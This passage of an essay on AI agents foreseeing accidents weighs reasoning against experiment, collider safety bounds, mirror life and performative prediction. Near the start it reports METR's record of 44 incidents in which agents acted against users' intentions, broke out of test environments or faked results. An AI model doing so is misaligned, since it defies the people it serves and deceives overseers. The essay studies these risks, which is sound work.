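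Each incident would also need a measure of severity, such as the cost of repair, the number of people affected, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Investigators would have to record what the agent predicted and test it by rerunning the agent with better information. Otherwise, a drop in incidents where agents disregarded harm they had foreseen could hide a rise in incidents where they failed to foresee it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and give outside investigators enough access to run the models and study their training data.

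Rare accidents would still be hard to measure. If a new model cut the rate of serious accidents from one in 1,000 runs to one in 2,000, researchers would need about 47,000 independent runs of both the old and new models to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were one in a million and one in two million, they would need about 47 million runs of each. Everyday use is probably the only large enough source of data on accidents that rare, but tasks and safeguards vary much more there than in a test.

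A fixed set of tests is also biased towards the negligible-accident view. Developers can train their models to avoid failures they have already seen, so the measured failure rate may fall even while agents start to fail in new ways. AISI considers spotting such new failures an urgent and open problem. Researchers would therefore have to keep the old tests for comparison and record what goes wrong when people give each new model work that no earlier model could do.

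## Whether reasoning can replace experiment in untested physical conditions

Tests like these can only show what an agent does once someone has given it the work. A capable enough agent might be able to work out what an untried action would do from data it already had, without waiting for results. The wheat system had results from forty fields and everything people had written about rivers and soil bacteria. Perhaps a more capable agent could have predicted the collapse of the fisheries from that alone. If so, acting outside tested conditions would be much less dangerous than it has looked so far.

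### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known case for this view is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars start to flicker in a pattern, changing once a second, and after about six weeks they stop. The message is half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo. Physicists eventually narrow its meaning to two theories. The bits either depict objects in a five-dimensional space or encode a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to simple rules). A second message arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The fifth message looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

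The humans in the story represent a superintelligence, which might think fast enough to spend the equivalent of years on each frame of a video. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

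He accepts that there are limits. On average, one more bit of data can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. This limit is generous, since 20 bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. A bit also gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and this second limit matters more for accidents.

Replying in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the computational physicist who writes as titotal agrees that the first few images would be hugely informative, and that an AI might infer from them that solid objects move in three dimensions. But the 2,001st frame would show almost nothing new, and no webcam could show that masses attract each other. By Newton's formula, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre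 towards the other in ten seconds. A gentle breeze would push on them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

An apple would also seem to fall in exactly the same way inside a spaceship accelerating upwards, and titotal includes this among the rival explanations that the AI couldn't rule out. The observation also slightly supports Yudkowsky's argument, because Einstein started from it on his way to general relativity. At the end of the essay, titotal admits that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that used neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

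Yudkowsky claimed that the AI would come up with general relativity, while titotal mostly shows that the AI couldn't confirm it, so they are partly arguing about different things. Coming up with the right theory may be enough to avoid accidents. If the wheat system had identified the possibility that a river species might pass the bacterium a gene, it would have had a reason to sample the river.

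There isn't much direct evidence for Yudkowsky's claim. In the LessWrong thread *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, readers discussed a program that had found physical laws in experimental data. One commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, agreed that the program didn't support what he had said and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Its programmers had told it to look for conserved quantities, in a situation they had chosen because that approach would work there.

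Titotal accepts that a real AI would know far more than it could learn from two pictures, because it could read the results of several centuries of experiments, including Cavendish's. But those experiments don't cover conditions that nobody has yet produced.

### Two theories that agree on everything so far

Suppose an agent is planning an experiment under such conditions. According to theory S, the experiment is safe. According to theory D, it causes a disaster. The agent starts out giving S a probability of 99% and D a probability of 1%, and the two theories make identical predictions about everything anyone has ever observed. Bayes' rule then gives

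P(D | data) / P(S | data) = [P(D) / P(S)] × [P(data | D) / P(data | S)] = (1/99) × 1

The last factor is 1 because the data are equally likely under both theories. It stays 1 after a billion more observations of the old kind, so the agent still gives D a probability of 1%, however fast it reasons.

Existing data can help distinguish S from D if the two theories differ even slightly in familiar conditions. Suppose some measurement comes out positive 50% of the time if S is true and 51% of the time if D is true. If S is true, about 46,000 measurements will typically bring the probability of D down from 1% to one in a million. People may have been making this measurement for decades without realising its relevance to the planned experiment, and a superintelligence might well notice the connection. Real theories seldom agree on everything, so this is a serious point in Yudkowsky's favour. But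 if the figure for D were 50.0001% instead of 51%, the agent would need over four trillion measurements.

Thinking can also change the 99% and the 1%. The agent might discover that D contradicts itself, or come up with a third theory better than either. But the brilliant physicists in Yudkowsky's story still had two theories after years of thought, and they needed a second message to decide between them.

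If the agent knew the risk of disaster was 1%, a disaster wouldn't count as an accident. But an accident could happen if the agent gave D a probability of one in a billion for a bad reason. Old data can't correct that mistake, because they leave either probability unchanged.

New data can correct a forecast even if they don't come from the full experiment. A laboratory measurement of how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons, for example, could have corrected the forecast for the Castle Bravo bomb.

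### A simpler theory of empty space

If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough disturbance might start a bubble of the lower-energy state that expands at close to the speed of light. No agent would survive this event, called false vacuum decay. Two readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether an AI could cause it by accident.

The first considered it unlikely that an AI would know enough to run such an experiment without also knowing the danger. The second also considered the accident very unlikely, but described how it could happen. Two theories might both explain everything that occurs naturally, even in black holes and supernovae, but differ about conditions that only an AI would create, where the simpler theory predicts nothing unusual and the more complicated one predicts the decay. An AI that preferred simpler theories would then run the experiment.

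Physicists thought of vacuum decay long before anyone had a way to cause it, which supports the first reader, at least for this danger. It is another case where knowing how something works reveals the hazard. But an agent that is aware of a danger still has to judge how likely it is.

In Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of reasoning that Yudkowsky uses as his standard, each extra bit in a theory's shortest description halves its initial probability. If the theory that predicts decay in the second reader's scenario takes 20 more bits to describe than the simpler theory, it starts out about a million times less likely. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-million chance still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. An agent would count those deaths if it kept both theories in mind, but not if it adopted the simplest theory and discarded the rest. So a preference for simple theories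 hides the danger only if the agent treats "unlikely" as "impossible", and a designer can avoid that. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, for instance, would plan for the decay if its threshold were high enough.

A bigger problem is that people disagree about how to count the bits in a theory. In a comment on titotal's essay, a reader suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory of gravity, or simpler. Titotal found that very hard to believe, since Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write and is much easier to program. The reader replied that the length of a program that simulates a theory is a poor measure of the theory's simplicity. Both theories predict almost the same force between two ordinary objects, so everyday measurements can't settle which one an agent should favour.

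If two sensible ways of writing down theories differ by 20 bits in the length they give a theory that predicts disaster, agents that use them will disagree about the chance of disaster by a factor of a million. The agents can't settle this with evidence from conditions that have already been tested. Cosmic rays can provide evidence about the safety of some particle experiments, but only where nature has already produced similar conditions.

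### When the equations are known but too hard to solve

In ordinary chemistry the agent has the opposite problem. Quantum mechanics describes everyday materials extremely well, so in principle a computer could replace much of a chemistry laboratory. But a direct calculation has to cover every possible combination of positions for the electrons. If each of N electrons can be at any of 10 points along each of three dimensions, the number of combinations is

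10^(3N)

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom in a salt crystal together have 28 electrons. That makes 10⁸⁴ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore approximate. The usual method, density functional theory (DFT), keeps track only of how densely the electrons fill each part of the material. One quantity they often want is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, which determines things like the colour of an LED. A cheap form of DFT often underestimates the band gap by a factor of two or more. A method called GW is much more accurate, but its cost grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, while the cost of cheap DFT grows with the third. If a calculation with 100 electrons takes one minute with cheap DFT and 100 minutes with GW, larger ones take:

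| Electrons | Cheap DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Even the full version of GW has been off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Physicists have no practical method that guarantees an error below 1% for every material someone might propose.

AI has helped researchers predict some properties of molecules and materials. In 2021 DeepMind published a version of density functional theory (DFT) that it had partly learned from data. Other researchers tested it on a new set of compounds and found it fairly accurate for about 70% of them, but for the rest the calculation never settled on an answer. Neural networks that learn the forces between atoms have been much more successful. They can simulate moving molecules on a laptop, which used to require a supercomputer, but they usually learn from DFT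 results and so reproduce its errors. Google has used AI to propose 2.2 million crystals that ought to be stable. Researchers at an automated laboratory reported making more than 40 new materials, but chemists who checked the results concluded that none of them was new.

Ma, Dugan and Soljačić, in *Predicting band gap from chemical composition*, take a much simpler approach and predict the band gap from a material's chemical formula alone. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but diamond has a large band gap and graphite has none, so no method that uses only the formula can be right about both. Someone has to supply information about how the atoms are arranged. Similarly, the band gap of a particular lump of silicon depends on its impurities and temperature, which even an exact solution of the equations for pure silicon wouldn't reveal.

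Readers of a forum essay about these limits objected that the equations governing how a protein folds are also far too hard to solve exactly, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures much better than earlier methods did. So a useful prediction may be possible even when an exact calculation is too hard. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* credits AlphaFold's success to specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. AlphaFold saves people from doing new experiments because it was trained on the results of many earlier ones. It should therefore be least reliable for molecules unlike any that people have studied, which are also the most likely to cause surprises.

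Approximate calculations are good enough for many safety decisions, as long as the agent knows roughly how wrong they can be. If a tank will burst at somewhere between 80 and 120 atmospheres, an engineer can run it at 20 without knowing the exact figure. An agent usually learns how large its errors can be by comparing earlier calculations with measurements.

No general method can calculate whether an infinite two-dimensional grid of quantum particles has a spectral gap, a difference in energy between its lowest state and the next one up. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved this in 2015. They designed the forces between neighbouring particles so that the grid's lowest-energy state encodes a computer program running, and whether the grid has a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program,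 so no procedure can determine for every such grid whether it has a gap.

This has little bearing on whether an agent can foresee an accident. Real materials are finite, and a computer can in principle calculate the gap for a finite grid, though it may take far too long. The theorem also leaves open how many particular cases are easy. A cautious agent might still care about one consequence, that some of these grids behave one way up to an enormous size and quite differently beyond it. Even careful measurements of small samples of such a material would be misleading.

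### Waiting for cells to grow

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed several limits on how much intelligence can speed up science, including the time cells and animals take to grow and a shortage of data, which he thought held back particle physicists more than a lack of intelligence did. He still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and to gradually find ways around some of these limits, for example by designing better experiments. His company sells AI, so he isn't a neutral judge, but a tenfold speed-up is modest compared with how much faster than people he expected AI to think.

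Faster thinking also makes it more tempting to skip tests. Suppose a project takes 100 days of thought and 100 days of testing. Skipping the tests would make it twice as fast. If an AI thinks a hundred times faster, the project takes 1 day of thought and 100 days of testing, and skipping the tests would make it about a hundred times faster. In a race with rivals, that temptation would be much harder to resist, even though the tests are just as necessary.

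Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) gives an example of how work can be divided between thought and experiment. Claude agents searched DNA databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. Anthropic thinks this would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent made the discovery while reading DNA from viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the agent noticed a long row of repeated units, each about 200 letters long, beside one of the genes.

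People then did all the laboratory work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they found small RNA molecules made from the repeated DNA, first in data from a 2022 experiment by other scientists and then in their own tests on *E. coli* bacteria. They haven't yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules, and nobody knows what the system does. The row of repeats resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but that doesn't show that the system can edit genes. Gustavo Sudre, who works on AI and genomics at King's College London, said that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

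Researchers at the University of Copenhagen question how much of this Claude did alone. They say they had been sharing their research with it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctorate there, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", Scripps News reports. He said he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work, but thought it more likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the company's account suggests. If he is right, the discovery is weaker evidence of what an AI can find by itself. Either way, the agents found the pattern in existing data in less than a day, but finding out what it does will take further experiments.

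### What to think through and what to test

The questions that the wheat system should have asked about its bacterium differ a lot in how far thought could have taken it:

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Can soil bacteria pick up genes from other species? | Existing knowledge |
| Would extra nitrogen in the river feed algae? | Existing knowledge and a rough calculation |
| Which species live in this river? | Water samples |
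| How often would they pass genes to the bacterium? | Tests in sealed tanks |
| How would the whole river change over ten years? | Possibly only the release itself |

Better reasoning helps most with the first two questions, and would have been enough to show that the release might be dangerous. No amount of reasoning could identify the undiscovered species in the river, but taking a water sample is safe and cheap. For the fourth question, theory might give a range so wide that the system would have to measure the rate, which it could do in a sealed tank without risking the river.

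A more capable agent should therefore need fewer tests and be better at choosing ones that are both safe and informative. It could look for a small experiment for which the two theories, S and D, predict different results. Running it can greatly lower p, the chance of a serious unforeseen effect, without the agent having to deduce everything from old data. This works only if the agent takes the time to run the test, and if whatever makes D dangerous also shows up on a small scale.

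The last question in the table is the hardest, because the only conclusive test may be the action the agent is worried about. If D predicts vacuum decay and is right, nobody would be left to record the result of the test. Near the end of Yudkowsky's story, humanity is fairly sure that its universe is a simulation running on an alien computer. People decide not to look for bugs in it, because they might accidentally shut themselves down.

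## How to bound the risk of a new experiment without predicting its details

An agent can sometimes rule out a disaster without knowing what its experiment will do, if much the same thing has already happened many times in nature without causing one. In 1978 a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss whether a particle accelerator might create an unknown, very dense form of matter that would swallow the Earth. They had theoretical reasons to doubt it. They also noted that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been hitting the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) reprints their one-page report.

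Physicists still use this argument because they can't test the safety of such an experiment directly. A drug company can give a new drug to a few people first, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that no such small trial is possible for a collider when the question is whether it could kill everyone.

If an event has happened n times without a disaster, and the chance of disaster is the same each time, that chance is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Using this rule requires no knowledge of what happens during the event, but the past events have to resemble the new one in every respect that affects the danger.

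### Counting collisions

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which began running near Geneva in 2008, can collide protons at an energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). A cosmic ray that hits a particle at rest needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match this. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, counted how many such cosmic rays have struck the Earth. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them hit each square centimetre every second, so over the Earth's whole surface and lifetime the number is

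(5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸ cm²) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷ s) ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

The LHC should produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in total in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have already put the Earth through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, the Sun through about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe through about 10³¹.

Counting only cosmic ray collisions with the Earth gives limited reassurance. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) puts the resulting limit on the risk at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for an upgraded LHC and calls it quite small. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a risk that high would mean about 110,000 expected deaths. The Earth's survival is also doubtful evidence, because nobody could have observed its destruction. The survival of distant stars is better evidence, because people would survive the destruction of one and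 might well see it.

### Debris that stays put

A collider sends two beams of equal energy at each other, so anything they create may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, whatever it creates flies on at nearly the speed of light. A dangerous object created by a cosmic ray could therefore pass through the Moon and out into space, while a slow one from a collider could settle inside the Earth.

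This possibility came up in 1999 over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York, which collides gold nuclei. Some people feared it would make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks (particles that ordinary nuclei lack). A negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it consumed the planet. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to think no such object could exist or that RHIC couldn't make one. They also calculated that iron nuclei from space had collided with iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times, though most of these collisions had less energy than RHIC's.

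Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, saw that the Moon's survival might prove nothing. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit its next nucleus, but a slow one could survive. So they looked for natural collisions that leave slow debris:

1. Two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet almost head-on in space.
2. Magnetic fields and thin gas bring any slow strangelet to rest close to where it formed.
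3. Over billions of years, some of these strangelets end up in the gas that forms new stars.
4. A dangerous strangelet would consume its star and release more energy than a supernova (an exploding star) usually does.
5. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae every thousand years, so strangelets can't be destroying many stars.

One paper concluded that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, this limits the risk to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

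Even this argument has a gap. If strangelets decay after a fraction of a second, those made in space would disappear long before reaching a star, but one made at RHIC might still have time to start consuming the matter around it. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this, though they found the necessary assumptions very unlikely. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that such gaps weaken only the limits based on astronomy, not the theoretical arguments.

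### How dense stars close the loophole

The main worry about the LHC was that it might make tiny black holes, which some theories with extra dimensions of space allow. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost instantly, but nobody has observed this, so *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) considers what would happen if they didn't evaporate.

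Most black holes made in particle collisions would start with an electric charge. A charged one made by a cosmic ray would slow down in ordinary matter and stop inside the Earth or, if it was heavier, inside the Sun. Both have survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. A neutral one made by a cosmic ray would probably hit only about one particle on its way through the whole Earth, and even the Sun couldn't stop it, but a slower one made at the LHC might stay inside the Earth.

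White dwarfs and neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars, could stop neutral black holes too. Whether a black hole would then grow fast enough to matter depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its familiar form to a stronger one. Nobody knows this distance, or whether it exists, but Giddings and Mangano didn't need to. If it is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know are at least a billion years old. Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges. They also assumed the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the stars, so an error in either is more likely to have exaggerated the danger.

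More powerful colliders have fewer natural precedents. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, did a similar analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy. The cosmic rays that match this machine have about 50 times as much energy as those that match the LHC, and are thousands of times rarer. Sokolov and Pshirkov ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge, which are easier to exclude than neutral ones. The most energetic cosmic rays observed would match a collider of roughly 400 TeV, so a more powerful collider would have no observed precedent.

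Dar and colleagues' limit also weakens quickly. It grows with the beam energy to the power of 3.2, and a beam of lead nuclei at the LHC has about 29 times the energy of a gold beam at RHIC, so the limit is almost 50,000 times weaker. For the same number of collisions over ten years, it rises from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about one in 1,000, which is too high to be reassuring. Ellis and colleagues relied mainly on a different argument, that strangelets would be fragile and the collisions are so hot that making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC's measurements supported this argument, so experience with a weaker machine partly made up for the missing precedents.

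### How small is small enough?

Dar and colleagues' limit on the risk from ten years of RHIC is 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that this risk of killing everyone should count as at least as bad.

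Kent stressed that this is a limit, not an estimate. The true risk may well be zero, but anyone who relies on the limit alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high. Dar and colleagues had said their result showed that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. At 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the limit would allow a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of Jaffe and colleagues' review said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they removed this after Kent criticised it.

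Kent compared these limits with British radiation rules, which don't accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the world's population gives a maximum yearly risk of about 10⁻¹⁵. He suggested 10⁻²² if future generations count too. The yearly chance that a 10-kilometre asteroid will hit the Earth is about 10⁻⁸, and some people would accept any new risk well below that. Others would point to the benefits of the research. Kent agreed that these might justify some risk, but said the scientists should then have argued for taking it instead of calling it negligible.

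A standard of 10⁻¹⁵ would be very hard to meet, because scientists make mistakes far more often than that.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much such mistakes matter. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the safety argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

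A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The full risk is

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

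A one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

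Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculations, models and theories. A calculation error destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made a modelling error by leaving out an important reaction. Lord Kelvin's error was in theory. He calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from inside. A superhuman predictor would presumably make very few calculation errors and far fewer modelling errors than people do, but it might do no better than Kelvin if the relevant phenomenon had left no trace in its data.

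Collider safety arguments have contained mistakes. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make black holes, but in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might (Johnson, 2017, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*). CERN, which runs the LHC, then argued that the collider was safe because any black holes would evaporate. After a leading expert questioned that theory in 2004, CERN commissioned the work on dense stars. Johnson also warns that few experts on such an experiment are disinterested. Four of the five members of the LHC's safety panel worked in CERN's theory division, and one of them later called the outcome of such reviews "a foregone conclusion".

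Another mistake concerned vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues compared RHIC's collisions with about 10⁴⁷ natural ones and put the risk below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. But if vacuum decay had reached the Earth, nobody would be alive to notice, so observers would always find that they had survived, however common it was. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. They avoided this problem by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. Their limit was 10⁻¹² a year, which is still tiny but more than 20 powers of ten weaker than the earlier one.

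The least certain number in Ord and colleagues' example is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk is only about two in a billion. A mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe doesn't weaken the bridge, and Jaffe and colleagues said the gaps in their limits don't make dangerous strangelets any more likely. This seems right, but a very low figure still needs a justification. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had yet given good grounds for a figure that low.

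Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though no argument is certain to be sound. Nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, they point out, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it. For real hazards, they recommend finding several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, both fail only one time in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is again one in a thousand, the possibility of flaws adds only one in a billion to the risk.

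Giddings and Mangano's case for the LHC has this structure. Any black holes it made should evaporate. If they don't, the same unknown physics would probably stop them from losing their charge, so the Earth and Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made. If that is wrong as well, dense stars would have stopped even uncharged black holes, and those stars have survived. But arguments about the same experiment are seldom fully independent. If a single mistake invalidates both arguments in the two-argument example one time in 10,000, flaws add about one in 10 million to the risk, a hundred times as much as before. To find such mistakes, the physicist Francesco Calogero proposed that one team assess the risk while a second tried as hard as it could to show that the experiment was dangerous.

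### A hundred thousand experiments

A one-in-a-million risk might be acceptable once. A very capable agent could run 100,000 new experiments, and if each carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

The total is very different if the experiments share a safety argument. Suppose again that the one in a million comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe given the flaw:

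| How the experiments are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Each has its own argument, and flaws are independent | 9.5% |
| All share one argument, and a flaw gives each experiment a separate one-in-a-thousand risk | 0.1% |
| All share one argument, and a flaw means that either all of them are deadly or none is | 0.0001% |

A laboratory that repeats the same collision is close to the last row. If the first collision is harmless, the rest probably are too. An agent that releases a different organism or chemical each time is closer to the first row, and it can infer little about the next release from its earlier successes. To keep its total risk to 0.1%, it would have to reduce the risk of each experiment to one in 100 million. A single argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw could establish a risk that low only if a flaw led to catastrophe less than one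 time in 100,000.

Sharing reduces the total in the table because the risk of each experiment stays at one in a million. But if an agent reached that figure by treating checks that share a weakness as independent, every one of its experiments is riskier than it thought.

### Mirror life

Cosmic rays don't help bound the risk of mirror bacteria. The amino acids in living things are nearly all left-handed and the sugars in DNA are right-handed; a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) advised scientists not to make one unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. The 38 authors, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, thought building one was probably at least a decade away.

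Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so many of these defences would probably fail against a mirror bacterium. The bacterium would also have trouble feeding, because most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and a mirror bacterium that lived by photosynthesis could make most of its own food.

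Nobody has found a mirror organism in nature, so n is zero and the 3/n rule gives no limit. Mirror life probably never arose, since an ordinary bacterium would have to reverse thousands of molecules at once to become a mirror bacterium. In that case, the survival of ordinary life is no evidence that mirror life is safe, though it would be mildly reassuring if mirror life had arisen and died out. The closest precedents are discouraging. In the early twentieth century, an Asian fungus killed billions of American chestnut trees that had little resistance to it. The fungus mainly attacked chestnuts, but many species might have weak defences against a mirror bacterium.

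A single mirror protein can't reproduce, so researchers can safely measure how immune cells respond to it without making a whole mirror bacterium. The results could strengthen or weaken the theoretical case, but they wouldn't show how well the bacterium would feed and compete outdoors.

The argument that mirror life is dangerous may also be flawed. Perhaps the bacterium would starve. But a mistake in that argument would only hold back some useful research, while wrongly concluding that mirror life is safe could kill billions of people. Like the pessimistic agents described earlier, Adamala and colleagues based their decision on the worst plausible case. Their proposal would sacrifice fairly little medical benefit, because most of the promise lies in single mirror molecules, which they didn't propose to restrict. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which research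 to restrict. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, could make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but would also be a big step towards a mirror cell.

The wheat system's bacterium had less natural precedent than the collider but more than mirror life. Soil bacteria have exchanged genes for billions of years, and many of them take nitrogen from the air, so each part of what went wrong had happened before. But no bacterium with that combination of abilities had lived in that river, so the system couldn't have estimated the risk from rivers that had survived one. The less an agent's designs resemble anything in nature, the weaker such limits on risk become, and the more its safety depends on theory that nobody has tested in those conditions.

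## What happens to prediction when the predictor changes the world

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas publishing a safety argument about a collider doesn't change how particles collide. Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate. A lender forecasts this correctly and charges the group extra interest to cover the risk. The higher payments cause more of them to default, raising the default rate to 8.4%. The lender raises its forecast to 8.4% and charges more, and then 9.4% default. If each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.4 points to the original 6%, the forecast and the default rate converge at 10%.

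A prediction is performative when it changes the outcome it is about because people or systems act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematical framework that most later work builds on. This matters for accidents because an agent with greater reach has more influence over what it is trying to predict, so growing reach could directly make its foresight worse.

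### A coin that responds to forecasts

Let D(θ) be the data that result once someone uses a model with settings θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is an observation and ℓ measures the error. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it has itself brought about, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged:

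θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that these can be different models. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a signal X, either +1 or −1, and forecasts the chance of heads as ½ + θX. The true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is how much the signal reveals and ε is how strongly the coin responds to the forecast.

Let μ be 0.2 and ε be 0.25, and suppose the signal is +1. A forecaster who ignores the response sets θ to 0.2 and forecasts heads 70% of the time, but heads comes up 75% of the time. Retraining moves θ to 0.25, then to 0.2625, and eventually to μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. There the forecast matches the outcome. Yet the average squared error is lowest when θ is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4:

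| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

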